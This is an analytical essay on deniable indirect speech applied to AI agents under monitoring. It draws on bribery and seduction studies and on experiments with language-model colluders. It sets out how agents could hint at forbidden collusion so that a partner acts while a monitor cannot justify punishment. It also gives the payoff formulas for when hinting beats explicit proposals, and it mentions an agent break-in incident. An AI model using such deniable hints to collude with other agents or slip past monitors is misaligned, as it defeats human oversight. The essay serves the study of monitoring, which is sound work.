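# Deniable indirect communication in monitored AI agents

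## Hints, deniability and the monitoring of AI agents

Deniable indirect communication means proposing something without stating it, so that a willing listener understands the proposal but the speaker can deny it to anyone who objects. Psychologists and philosophers have studied it in bribes, threats and sexual advances. Researchers now also look for it among AI agents. These are language models that carry out multi-step tasks, use software tools and message one another, often while another system reads what they write.

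The standard example is a driver who has been pulled over for running a red light and wonders whether to bribe the officer. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) compares several things he might say. "If you let me go, I will give you $50" is an outright offer. "Is there some way to take care of it here?" is a hint that leaves the officer to infer the offer. A promise never to do it again barely suggests a bribe. The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. An outright offer sets him free if the officer takes bribes and gets him arrested if not. The hint also works on a corrupt officer, but an honest one will probably only write the ticket, since a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that those words were a bribe.

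The driver is the speaker. A corrupt officer is the partner, whom the speaker hopes to recruit, and an honest officer is the monitor, who reads or hears the message and can punish it. The driver faces one officer who could turn out to be either, whereas for AI agents the partner and monitor are usually separate and both read the same message. A sanction is any loss the monitor can impose, such as arrest for the driver, or a lower training reward or shutdown for an AI agent. Directness is how plainly a message states what it proposes, and uptake is the probability that the partner acts on it as the speaker intended.

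Hinting can help only if the partner and the monitor need different levels of certainty before they act. *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (Lee and Pinker, 2010) gives illustrative numbers: a corrupt officer wants to be 80% sure he has heard a bribe offer before he takes the money, while an honest one wants to be 99% sure before he makes an arrest. These are the partner's threshold and the monitor's threshold. A message that leaves its hearer between 80% and 99% sure falls in the deniable range, where it is clear enough for the partner to act on but too unclear for the monitor to punish. The honest officer waits for more certainty because some innocent drivers also ask whether they can settle the matter on the spot, and arresting one of them may bring a lawsuit. Raising a monitor's threshold lowers its false-positive rate, the share of innocent messages it flags, but widens the deniable range.

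### What is said and what is meant

A hint works because people routinely mean more than their words state. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker may mean that the friend is the type to steal, without having said so. Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature. The listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to contribute something useful to the conversation. The remark about prison seems irrelevant unless the speaker thinks the friend might be dishonest. The speaker knows that the listener can work this out and does nothing to prevent it, so the listener concludes that this is what the speaker means.

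Each step of this reasoning depends on something besides the words, so the speaker can deny the implied meaning. The speaker can cancel the inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Barb answers an invitation to a party with "I have to work", which normally means that she isn't coming, but wouldn't have meant that if she had added that she might be able to leave early. A speaker can also mislead without lying, by saying something true that implies something false. And often more than one assumption would make sense of a remark, so a speaker who is challenged can choose the most innocent meaning. Grice noted that the comment about prison could equally mean that the colleagues were treacherous. He thought many implied meanings are indeterminate in this way, with an open list of possible interpretations.

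Deniability requires more than being able to cancel a meaning. Lee and Pinker point to sentences like "Some men are chauvinists; indeed, all are", where the speaker withdraws an inference for effect and every listener understands. The driver, by contrast, wants his remark to count as a bribe offer if the officer is corrupt but not if the officer is honest.

A possible denial does not always help, either. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, gave 507 people short stories about someone who had misled a friend by implication. In one, Tommy has spent the afternoon with a new student, Sara, and tells Thelma that he "went to the laundry room". When Thelma finds out, Tommy either says that he never claimed to be doing his laundry and was only helping Sara with the washing machine, or offers no denial. The denial made no significant difference to how much people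 blamed him, but whether he had a motive to mislead did. Readers lose nothing by blaming a character in a story, so the experiment does not show what a monitor would do if it had something to lose from a wrongful punishment.

Philosophers disagree about where the protection comes from. Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, holds that speakers become liable once every reasonable reading of their words commits them to the hidden message. Sam Berstler argues, according to MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?* (2026), that people often get away with denials that nobody believes. To cover both views, deniability here means a speaker's ability to disown the intended meaning without being refuted or punished. It therefore depends partly on the audience, since a speaker may be able to disown the meaning of a sentence in court but not to a suspicious spouse.

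### Hints, codes and silence

Unlike a code, a hint can be understood without a key. Two agents might agree that a message with an even number of sentences means "go ahead", and an outsider who doesn't know the rule can't learn this from the message. Researchers call concealing one message inside another steganography. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that look for accomplices under a monitor, points out that an indirect message need not contain any hidden information. Its force can come from circumstances everyone can see: who is present, what each stands to gain, and that someone is watching. For example, "Is there some way to take care of it here?" is an offer of a bribe when a driver says it to a traffic officer at the roadside, but an ordinary question at a shop counter.

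Grice gives a borderline example in which two adults talk in front of a child, and one is deliberately obscure, "though not too obscure", so that the other adult will understand and the child will not. The adults have not agreed on a key, but their privacy still depends on the child not understanding. The driver's hint would remain deniable even if the officer fully understood it, so an honest officer can be nearly certain of what he has heard and still decide not to make the arrest.

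Codes and hints call for different remedies. A code is defeated once someone breaks it, so a better-informed or more intelligent monitor is a natural remedy. More intelligence may help little against a hint if the monitor already understands it but lacks the proof required to act. Rephrasing every message before delivery could wreck a code built on word choice or sentence counts, but it is less likely to remove a hint. Grice observed that an implied meaning usually attaches to what the speaker has said and not to the particular words, so a paraphrase carries it too. A faithful paraphrase of the driver's question, for example, would still hint at a bribe.

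Kaushik and colleagues' definition requires only that the partner act and the monitor not punish, so it covers both a monitor that failed to understand the message and one that understood but held back. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to find out what the monitor took the message to mean.

Silence is different again because it gives the partner nothing to act on. The driver who keeps quiet gets a ticket from either sort of officer. Some omissions do communicate, and an omission that a listener can read this way is a hint. *Omissive Implicature* (Swanson, 2016) discusses a company spokesman who is asked whether convicts lie buried at a certain site. He answers "Possibly, quite possibly" and pointedly fails to add that there might be none. Collusion doesn't always need messages either. Kaushik and colleagues cite work in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the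 competitive level without communicating.

This makes counts of flagged messages hard to interpret. If monitored agents produce fewer of them, the agents may have stopped proposing forbidden things, as intended, or they may have switched to hints or a code.

### How agents talk and what a monitor reads

An AI agent works in turns. At each turn, the model receives its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and any new messages. It then writes a response, which may include an action such as a command to run a program. Agents that work together often post to a shared channel. In one experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, three, five or seven agents discuss an engineering project in a simulated office chat. Every round, each agent posts one message, which all the other agents and the monitor can read, and may also update a private scratchpad that carries its notes forward. Message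 traffic can be heavy outside experiments too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, roughly 1,200 agents were involved, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

At that volume, the monitor is more likely to be another language model than a person. It may read only the messages, or it may also see the agents' actions or their chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists monitoring this reasoning as one layer of oversight, alongside safety training, behavioral testing and automated code review. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*,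 monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) gives its monitor another source, the activations inside the network while an agent writes each message.

The driver's hint protects him partly because the police officer cannot look up what he was thinking. If an agent's written reasoning spells out the plan, however, softening the public message does not hide the plan from a monitor that reads both.

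### Two ways of adapting to a monitor

A model can change its wording in response to a monitor either through training or within a single run, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. If the monitor's verdict lowers the reward, the wordings it flags should become rarer. This effect is called training pressure. The model doesn't have to reason about the monitor, because the algorithm reinforces attempts that happen to use softer phrasing and so avoid the penalty. Lee and Pinker similarly allow that people may choose their words strategically without knowing why they chose them. The changes from training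 stay in the weights and affect later conversations, including ones that nobody monitors.

Adaptation within a run doesn't change the model's weights. The model reads its record of earlier messages and their results, and words its next message accordingly. Kaushik and colleagues set up such a run with 50 rounds. After each round, the speaker saw whether the partner had joined in and how many points, from 0 to 35, the monitor had deducted. The partner and the monitor started each round with no record of earlier ones, so only the speaker could learn from them. This kind of adaptation lasts only as long as the record, so it is lost when the same model starts with an empty one.

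In that experiment, the speaker was also explicitly told to find wording that the monitor would punish lightly but that would still recruit the partner. The instructions didn't mention indirectness, but they did tell the model to look for a way past the monitor. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do when told to evade monitoring, and leaves open whether an agent with ordinary instructions would also become indirect.

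### The prediction

We should expect agents to shift towards hints only if three conditions hold. First, the monitor must punish wording, because softer language does not help an agent if the monitor ignores messages and punishes only the forbidden act. Second, the speaker must still need to inform the partner where the monitor can read the message. The colluders in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* share a channel that the monitor cannot see, so they can plan there and have little reason to hint in public. Third, softening the wording must reduce the punishment faster than it reduces the partner's understanding.

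A hint may bring a lighter sanction than an outright proposal but be less likely to win the partner's help. To compare these two effects, both must be measured by their value to the speaker. In an invented example, the partner's help is worth 40 points. An outright proposal wins that help 95% of the time and brings an average sanction of 30 points, for a net gain of 8. A hint wins it 85% of the time and brings an average sanction of 15 points, for a net gain of 19, so the speaker does better to hint. If the hint worked only half the time, it would net 5 points, and the outright proposal would be better. If the sanctions on both messages were heavy enough, the speaker would do best to stay silent.

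To test the prediction, an experimenter has to measure directness separately from its effects. Lee and Pinker define directness by the number of inferential steps between the literal sentence and the intended meaning, a sensible definition in theory, but the steps are hard to count in practice. Kaushik and colleagues have a separate language model rate each message from 1 (no suggestion of the forbidden act) through 4 (an indirect suggestion) to 7 (an outright proposal). This method is workable, although the model's ratings of indirectness may differ from a person's. The experimenter then has to measure uptake and sanction at each level of directness, and run the same task without a monitor for comparison.

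Several results would count against the prediction. Lee and Pinker say that their theory fails if people who favor hints do not also expect a corrupt officer to act on less evidence than an honest one. Among AI agents, if uptake falls as quickly as punishment, hinting has no advantage and a shift towards it would need another explanation. If agents hint just as much when no monitor is present, the habit probably has another source, perhaps the polite human prose they were trained on. If flagged messages disappear and the agents' partners also stop acting, the agents have most likely stopped communicating.

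## When speaking indirectly pays

Pinker and colleagues used a short mathematical model to work out when hinting is the best option for a driver stopped by a police officer. The same arithmetic applies to a later laboratory game, which replaces the officer, whose character the driver doesn't know, with a known partner and a separate monitor. This setup is closer to an AI agent's position.

### The driver's costs

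In the model, a bribe costs the driver c₀, a ticket costs c₁ and an arrest for bribery costs c₂. The bribe must cost less than the ticket, or the driver would have no reason to offer one, and the arrest must cost more than the ticket, or the driver would always offer a bribe. A share q of the officers are honest, so the driver meets a corrupt one with probability 1 − q.

The driver chooses how direct to be, d, from 0 (no suggestion of a bribe) to 1 (an explicit offer). The officer treats the remark as an attempted bribe with probability p, which rises with d. In that case, a corrupt officer takes the money and an honest one arrests the driver. Otherwise, the officer writes the ticket. The driver's expected loss is therefore c₀p + c₁(1 − p) with a corrupt officer and c₂p + c₁(1 − p) with an honest one.

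Suppose that both kinds of officer respond alike, so that p is the same for both. Weighting the two costs by the shares of officers gives an overall expected cost, y, which simplifies to:

y = c₁ + p[q(c₂ − c₀) − (c₁ − c₀)]

When p is zero, the driver's cost is the price of the ticket, and it changes with p at a constant rate, the amount in square brackets. If that amount is negative, he should offer the bribe outright to make p as high as possible. If it is positive, he should keep quiet to keep p at zero. The amount turns positive when the share of honest officers rises above (c₁ − c₀)/(c₂ − c₀). The cost of a hint falls between the costs of these two options, so a hint is never better than both.

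In an invented example, the bribe costs $50, the ticket $150 and the arrest $1,000. The critical share of honest officers is then 100/950, or about 10.5%. If 5% of officers are honest, silence costs $150, an open offer costs $97.50 on average, and a hint that officers act on half the time costs $123.75. If half are honest, the figures are $150, $525 and $337.50. In both cases, the cost of the hint is exactly midway between the other two. Pinker and colleagues draw this case with p rising in a straight line as directness rises, but the shape of the curve makes no difference as long as both kinds of officer share it.

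Now let them respond differently. Write Lh(d) for the probability that an honest officer acts at directness d, and Lc(d) for the probability that a corrupt one does. The expected cost becomes:

y = q[c₂Lh(d) + c₁(1 − Lh(d))] + (1 − q)[c₀Lc(d) + c₁(1 − Lc(d))]

In the simplest version, each officer has a threshold below which he never acts and above which he always does. The corrupt officer's threshold is lower. With the same invented prices, the driver's costs are as follows.

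| What the driver says | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average, 5% honest | Average, 50% honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a bribe | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| A hint between the thresholds | $50 | $150 | $55 | $100 |
| An open offer | $50 | $1,000 | $97.50 | $525 |

The hint beats silence by (1 − q)(c₁ − c₀) because it still works on corrupt officers. It beats the open offer by q(c₂ − c₁) because it avoids arrest by honest ones. Both amounts are positive whenever there are some officers of each kind, so the driver no longer needs to know the exact mix to decide to hint.

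Real officers probably don't switch from never to always at a single point. Pinker and colleagues note that the result survives if the responses follow smooth S-shaped curves, over a wide range of values, provided that the corrupt officers' curve rises first. A slightly plainer remark is then worthwhile as long as:

(1 − q)(c₁ − c₀) × the rise in Lc > q(c₂ − c₁) × the rise in Lh

At low directness, plainer wording helps the driver because it mostly wins over corrupt officers. At high directness, the corrupt officers are already accepting, and plainer wording mostly provokes arrests. The driver does best at the level where the gain from being slightly plainer equals the added risk of arrest. A hint works best because corrupt officers start responding at lower directness than honest ones do. A lower overall response from honest officers would not be enough. If they were half as likely as corrupt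 officers to act at every level of directness, the gain and the risk would stay in the same proportion throughout, and the driver would again do best at one of the extremes.

The formula's main simplification is that it holds the officers' responses fixed. If innocent drivers stopped making similar remarks, an honest officer could safely arrest anyone who hinted, and Lh would shift towards Lc.

### A known partner and a separate monitor

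*What happens in vagueness* (Massenkoff, DeScioli and colleagues, 2025) uses a game without the driver's uncertainty about his listener. A schemer and an accomplice can take money from a third player, the mark, while a fourth, the cop, may be watching. The schemer is the speaker, the accomplice is the partner and the cop is the monitor.

In Kaushik and colleagues' adaptation of the game for language models, the speaker and the partner start with 40 points each and the mark with 150. The speaker sends the partner a message, and then each of them separately chooses to take or to pass. A player who tries to take loses 10 points. If both try, they split 100 points from the mark, so each finishes with 80. If only one tries, that player finishes with 30 and the other keeps 40. If both pass, both keep 40. The monitor reads the message but never learns whether the speaker tried to take. It can deduct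 up to 35 points from the speaker but none from the partner.

Let c, without a subscript, be uptake, the probability that the partner takes, and let s be the average sanction. A speaker who takes gets 80 points with probability c and 30 otherwise, less the sanction, so the expected payoff is 80c + 30(1 − c) − s, or:

U = 30 + 50c − s

Suppose an outright proposal always wins the partner over (c = 1) and always draws the full deduction (s = 35), so it earns 30 + 50 − 35 = 45 points. A vague message that wins the partner over 90% of the time and draws a deduction of 15 earns 30 + 45 − 15 = 60. The speaker loses 5 points from reduced cooperation but avoids 20 points of deduction. A vague message earns more than an outright one exactly when the deduction falls by more than 50 times the drop in c. In this example, the vague message does better as long as it wins the partner over more than 60%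 of the time. Because the deduction can fall by at most 35 points, a vague message can't do better if it lowers c by 0.7 or more.

The speaker can also send a harmless message and pass, which earns 40 points if it draws no deduction. A proposal is therefore worth making only when 50c is greater than 10 + s, so an outright proposal that draws the full 35-point deduction must succeed more than 90% of the time. Kaushik and colleagues point out that, because deductions are capped, a successful outright proposal still earns 45 points, slightly more than passing. The monitor can therefore reduce the profit from collusion but can't eliminate it when a proposal is certain to succeed.

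Once the speaker has sent the message, he loses the same deduction whether he takes or passes, so taking is better whenever uptake exceeds 20%. The partner has the same payoffs without the deduction. If he cares only about his average points, he should take when he is more than 20% sure that the speaker will. The payoffs make this threshold low, and it would be much higher for a riskier joint action. If trying to take used up 40 points instead of 10, success would leave each player with 50 and a lone attempt would leave a player with nothing, so the partner would need to be 80% sure. Hints should therefore work best where a partner loses little by misreading them.

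By contrast, the monitor's own points don't explain its threshold, because it loses nothing by deducting. A monitor designed only to protect the mark could deduct the full 35 points for every suspicious message. If monitors are more lenient toward vague messages, something else must explain it.

The driver's problem has the same form as this game. His expected cost can be rewritten as:

y = c₁ − (1 − q)(c₁ − c₀)Lc(d) + q(c₂ − c₁)Lh(d)

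The middle term is the value of cooperation multiplied by uptake, and the last term is the expected sanction. The speaker's 50 points correspond to the driver's (1 − q)(c₁ − c₀). The theory therefore doesn't require uncertainty about the listener.

The formula also implies that a speaker with more to gain should speak more plainly. If the partner's help were worth 500 points instead of 50, the vague message in the example would lose 50 points in cooperation to save 20 in punishment, so the outright proposal would be better. An agent that badly needs another agent's help may therefore be easier to catch than one with a minor scheme, if both face the same sanction.

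In the human game, speakers did choose and write vaguer messages when the cop was watching, and these usually still recruited the accomplice.

### Do people weigh words this way?

Lee and Pinker had earlier tested the theory with imagined encounters. They recruited 51 Harvard undergraduates for an online questionnaire about bribing police officers. Only 26 finished it, and the researchers dropped three of those for repeatedly giving the same answer.

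Participants imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic where the police stop travelers on false charges of speeding. They visited eight counties, which differed in the share of honest officers and in the prices of a bribe, a ticket and a bribery fine. The ratio of these prices was 1 : 9 : 10 in half the counties and 1 : 2 : 10 in the rest. An expensive ticket gives the driver more reason to risk offering a bribe. If officers all responded alike, an open offer would pay with up to 89% of them honest under the first set of prices, but only up to 11% under the second. Participants then divided 100 points among four remarks by how much they liked each. The remarks ranged from "I've really learned my lesson" to "If I give you a fifty, will you just let me go?"

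Participants favored plainer remarks when tickets were relatively expensive and vaguer ones when more of the officers were honest, although nobody had told them to attend to directness. The prediction that the theory depends on also held. For each of the three indirect remarks, participants thought a corrupt officer was more likely to take the bribe than an honest one was to make an arrest. With the open offer, nearly all of them thought both outcomes were certain.

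This is modest evidence. The sample was small, and half the volunteers dropped out. Participants had also practiced on four scenarios in which the researchers gave them feedback based on the model's predictions, so they may have learned its logic from the practice. The practice remarks were worded differently, so participants at least had to apply what they learned to new sentences. Their estimates also reflect what people expect of police officers, not how officers behave, but a speaker's choice of words depends on what the speaker expects.

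Participants still spread their points towards vaguer remarks when every officer was corrupt, even though an open offer then carried no risk. In a pilot study, participants had favored the vaguest remark so heavily that the researchers tried to counter this by adding that the traveler had met the officers off duty in a bar the night before. When every officer was honest, the answers clustered tightly at the vague end. Money cannot explain this asymmetry. Lee and Pinker suspected that people also dread the embarrassment of offering a bribe to someone who turns it down.

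### Awkwardness and common knowledge

That suspicion leads to the second part of the theory, which concerns relationships. A diner who offers a maître d' money for a quick table risks no fine, but a journalist who tried it for the magazine *Gourmet* reported feeling very anxious beforehand and resorted to indirect lines such as "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation".

Pinker and colleagues explain this with a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, in which human relationships fall into a few types. In dominance, one person decides and the other defers. In communality, people share freely, as families and close friends do. In reciprocity, they trade favors or goods. A maître d' normally assigns tables as he pleases, which is dominance, but a bribe treats him as a trading partner. If he refuses it, he and the diner have openly disagreed about their relationship, and both feel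 awkward. The same formula applies as at the roadside, except that the penalty is awkwardness instead of arrest.

Lee and Pinker tested whether willing and unwilling listeners also have different thresholds when no law is involved. They asked 83 online respondents about Michael, who makes a sexual overture to his colleague Lisa while driving her home after dinner. Respondents judged how likely Lisa was to accept if she was attracted to him, and how likely she was to rebuff and shun him if she was offended. For every indirect wording, they rated an attracted Lisa as more likely to accept than an offended Lisa was to rebuff and shun him.

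This still doesn't explain why people only hint at a proposal when everyone understands the hint, as with an invitation to come up and see some etchings. In the third part of their theory, Pinker and colleagues answer that a direct statement creates common knowledge. Two people have common knowledge of something when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Suppose Harry mentions his etchings and Sally declines. She knows what he wanted, and he knows that she turned him down. But she can wonder whether he thinks her naive, and he can wonder whether she thinks he missed the refusal. They can therefore keep up the pretense that they are just friends, which they couldn't do if he had asked her outright to have sex.

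To test this, Lee and Pinker gave 31 Harvard undergraduates a paper questionnaire about a bribe, a threat and a seduction, each in four wordings. All but one thought the officer would be 100% certain that an open offer was a bribe. For a thinly veiled offer, the most common answer and the median were both 99%. The researchers took this as a sign that people sharply distinguish certainty from anything less. But the answer sheet listed 99% and 100% as separate options, labeled virtual and absolute certainty, which encouraged participants to make that distinction.

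The questions about nested beliefs gave better evidence. Participants estimated how sure the officer would be that a bribe was intended, how sure the driver would be that the officer had understood, and so on through several layers. Their estimates stayed close to 100% at every layer for the open offer, but fell with each layer for hints, and fell faster when the hints were vaguer.

Participants thought that a friend who heard about the overture later would be *more* certain of Michael's meaning than Lisa herself. Lee and Pinker had predicted that a hint would lose force as people passed it on, since outsiders lack the context. Hints may therefore protect less against third parties than the theory assumes, although participants still rated the friend as less than certain.

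### The politeness alternative

Before this work, the leading explanation of indirect speech was politeness. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson argued that a request threatens the listener's "face", meaning their standing and their freedom to do as they like. The threat grows with the listener's power over the speaker, the social distance between them and the size of the imposition. As it grows, speakers move from blunt requests to friendly or deferential phrasing, and then to hints, the politest option.

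Lee and Pinker tested the two explanations against each other in a study that 114 people completed. In one scenario, a new employee at a finance firm needs help with a statistical analysis. Its eight versions varied whether he asks a peer or a supervisor, whether that person is an old roommate or a near stranger, and whether the help would take a few minutes or more than three hours. Participants chose among one blunt request, two polite ones and two hints. The polite request that was deferential but direct was the most common choice in all eight versions, with 34% to 60% of the choices. The two hints together got 21% to 34%. In the scenarios about a bribe, a threat and a seduction, hints got 58%, 86% and 91%, respectively.

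The seduction scenario is the strongest evidence that politeness alone doesn't explain hinting. Participants rated Michael and Lisa as much closer in power and social distance than the employee and a supervisor he hardly knew, yet the seduction scenario produced the most hinting. Politeness had some effect. A more powerful listener and a larger imposition each raised the rating of the milder hint by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, which is too little to account for the difference between asking for help and offering a bribe.

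In *The puzzle of indirect speech*, Terkourafi (2011) objected that the strategic account covers too little, because people also hint to those they are close to when they have nothing to deny. An indirect remark may then emphasize what they have in common or express who the speaker is. Terkourafi proposed a theory with several components, in which different and sometimes opposing motives lead to the same indirect form. One example is a mother telling her daughter, "The baby is going to the other room."

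Pinker (2011), in *Indirect Speech, Politeness, Deniability, and Relationship Negotiation*, conceded that indirect speech requires some cooperation and may serve several functions. He doubted that the mother's remark was a request at all. If it was, he suggested, she was avoiding giving orders to a grown daughter, which would still be relationship negotiation. He also rejected the idea that directness, rather than hinting, needs explaining when a hint would do. He argued that speakers must have a reason to hint, because hints are inefficient and open to misunderstanding.

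The two sides disagree most over that last assumption. Terkourafi, in *The importance of being indirect*, denies that an indirect remark always has a direct alternative, since plain statements can only partly express some thoughts or experiences. Terkourafi, Katsos and Soltys (2014), in *Disentangling Politeness Theory and the Strategic Speaker approach*, add immediacy and intimacy as motives for indirect speech. These objections are convincing against treating all indirect speech as strategic, but they are weaker against the claim about bribes and illicit schemes, where the speaker clearly has a direct alternative and a reason to avoid it.

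An experimenter can test whether a speaker is indirect out of politeness or strategy by raising the penalty and changing nothing else. Power, social distance and the size of the request stay the same, so only a strategic speaker should change the wording.

### What needs feelings and what needs only payoffs

Plausible deniability, the part of the theory that the formulas express, depends only on uptake, the sanction and the value of the partner's help, so it does not require feelings.

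The relationship part applies to an AI agent only if a rebuff harms the agent. In the 2025 game, a speaker whose partner doesn't join loses the 10 points spent on the attempt but has no friendship to spoil. A language model may still write as if a blunt proposal were embarrassing, but only because it learned to do so from human writing.

The effects of common knowledge depend only partly on human psychology. Harry and Sally's pretense depends on pride and on a friendship they want to keep. But any two agents who lose by acting alone need some assurance that the other will act, and a hint gives them less assurance than a plain statement, whatever they feel. A sharp line at certainty can also come from a rule. If a monitor were instructed to punish only explicit proposals, an agent would gain by stopping just short of one.

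People may also hint to spare their own conscience. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *An Indecent Proposal*, asked 155 people to rate direct and indirect versions of unethical propositions, such as bribing a maître d'. Participants thought the indirect versions were easier to get away with and more morally permissible. Ease of getting away with it was the better predictor of how likely they thought a stranger was to make the proposition, but moral permissibility was a much better predictor of how likely they thought they were to make it themselves. A second study used a situation with no listener. Participants read about someone who glances at another student's test paper and changes some answers, and then rated how likely they would be "to check your answers" or "to cheat on the test". They rated themselves and others as slightly more likely to do it when it was described as checking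 answers.

All these answers are about imagined conduct, and people may not know what would influence them in practice. But if the effect is real, it gives speakers a reason to be vague that has nothing to do with a monitor. A language model could show the same pattern even without a conscience. If safety training made it refuse plainly described wrongdoing more reliably than euphemistic versions, it would go along with vague schemes more often than with blunt ones, and its own proposals might be vague even when nobody was reading them.

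## Why a monitor that understands may not punish

Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between the partner's threshold and the monitor's. It does not explain why people leave a hint unchallenged when they are almost certain what it meant, and philosophers disagree about the reason.

### Where the two thresholds come from

In the 2025 collusion game, passing is worth 40 points to the partner. If p is his confidence that the speaker will take, then taking is worth 30 + 50p on average, so he should take when:

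30 + 50p > 40, or p > 0.2

The monitor weighs different mistakes. It can punish an innocent speaker or spare a guilty one. Suppose it counts one wrongful punishment as bad as k missed offenders, and let p now be its confidence that the speaker proposed collusion. Punishing has an expected cost of k(1 − p), and sparing has an expected cost of p. The monitor should punish when:

k(1 − p) < p, or p > k/(k + 1)

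With the traditional ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Messages are therefore deniable when they leave their readers between 20% and 91% confident.

Each threshold equals the loss from acting by mistake divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from holding back by mistake. The partner loses 10 points by taking alone and misses out on 40 by passing when the speaker takes, so its threshold is 10/50 and its k is, in effect, one quarter.

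| Missed offenders as bad as one wrongful punishment (k) | Monitor's threshold | Deniable range in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | none |
| 1 | 50% | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% to 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 20% to 91% |
| 99 | 99% | 20% to 99% |

The bottom row represents Lee and Pinker's honest officer, who wants to be 99% sure before punishing. A monitor could eliminate the range by using the top row's threshold, but it would punish speakers it estimated were almost 80% likely to be innocent.

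The partner's confidence is about whether the speaker will act, while the monitor's is about whether the speaker proposed collusion. If the partner expects 80% of speakers who propose collusion to go through with it, and no other speakers to act, he must be 25% rather than 20% sure that the speaker proposed it, which narrows the range only slightly.

### Choosing the ratio

The figure of ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". *The Blackstone ratio, modified* (2025) re-examines this line. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi collected such ratios from American courts and urged judges to turn them into a percentage that jurors could apply.

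The ratio doesn't have to be ten, however. *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice* reanalyzed four surveys conducted in different countries between 1985 and 2006 and found that people increasingly rejected Blackstone's principle. Whoever sets up a monitor has to choose a value for k or let the monitor apply its own.

The ratio of errors that results also depends on the mix of messages the monitor reads, so it may not equal k. Suppose a monitor with a 91% threshold reads 1,000 messages that it rates 99% likely to be guilty and 1,000 that it rates 5% likely, and that its ratings are accurate. It punishes 10 innocent speakers and misses 50 offenders, a ratio of one to five. With the same threshold but only 100 messages of the less suspicious kind, it would still punish 10 innocent speakers but miss only 5 offenders, a ratio of two to one.

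The right value of k also depends on how everyone responds to the threshold. Mungan (2011), in *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials*, points out that innocent people may take burdensome precautions to avoid a false conviction, and that in some circumstances this burden is enough to justify a higher standard of proof. Agents under a strict monitor might similarly avoid useful phrases that sound suspicious, or stop discussing legitimate plans. These precautions would be a reason for leniency, but, as with the innocent drivers, they would also make the suspicious phrases better evidence of guilt.

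*One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* notes that if a lenient system leads to more crime, it also leads to more arrests and more chances for error, so it could convict more innocent people in total even while convicting a smaller share of them. A monitor that always excuses hints could have the same problem if agents learn to hint more often.

*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) rejects Blackstone's ratio as a basis for the standard of proof. It proposes comparing a person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with their risk of becoming a victim of someone falsely acquitted. This seems a better starting point for AI agents, because the designer has to consider what a missed proposal would lead to. Missing a plan to skip a dull task matters much less than missing a plan to disable a security system, so one value of k is unlikely to suit both.

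### The problem of the 99% bribe

These calculations don't easily explain why an officer would let a thinly veiled bribe pass. When Lee and Pinker asked students how sure an officer would be that such an offer was a bribe, the most common answer was 99%, so an officer with a threshold of 91% should make the arrest. He could be holding back because he considers a false arrest more than 99 times as bad as a missed bribe, but that is a strong assumption for a traffic stop.

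Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, sharpens the problem with a driver called Bassa, whom an officer catches doing 50 mph in a 30 zone. Bassa mentions that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle the matter right now. When the officer warns him that bribery is illegal, he replies that he only wanted to pay the fine on the spot. Three claims about this exchange each seem true:

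1. Bassa has made it clear that he is offering a bribe.
2. The officer is not in a position to hold him responsible for offering one.
3. When it is clear that someone has done something, others can ordinarily hold that person responsible for it.

These claims cannot all be true. Peet argues that the charge would fail in court because Bassa's wording doesn't give the officer enough to show that he made the offer, so saying that the officer holds back because the charge would fail does not resolve the conflict.

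### Does a denial take knowledge away?

One solution comes from a 2023 account of deniability by the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou. In their initial version, as Berstler explains in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, a speaker has deniability if, once she denies the hidden meaning, the hearer does not know that she meant it. They add that people may treat something as a reason for action only if they know it.

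Berstler illustrates this with a case adapted from Camp. A white realtor tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a historically Black town nearby, which she calls "a more transitional neighborhood". The man asks whether she is saying this because they are Black, and she denies it. He finds the denial outrageous. But if he still does not actually know what she meant, on this account he cannot properly file a discrimination complaint or even resent her privately. The account thus explains how a denial can work even when it is not believable.

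Dinges and Zakkou's final version drops the fixed requirement of knowledge. It instead requires that, after the denial, the hearer's evidence not entitle him to treat the hidden meaning as a reason for a particular response. A remark can therefore be deniable for one purpose but not another. The couple might have enough evidence to find another realtor but not to file a complaint.

Peet objects that a denial everyone expects cannot take away knowledge. The officer can predict that Bassa will deny offering a bribe whether he is guilty or innocent. Because the denial is equally likely either way, it does not change the odds that he is guilty. And if the officer did know about the bribe until Bassa denied it, she should arrest him before he can speak.

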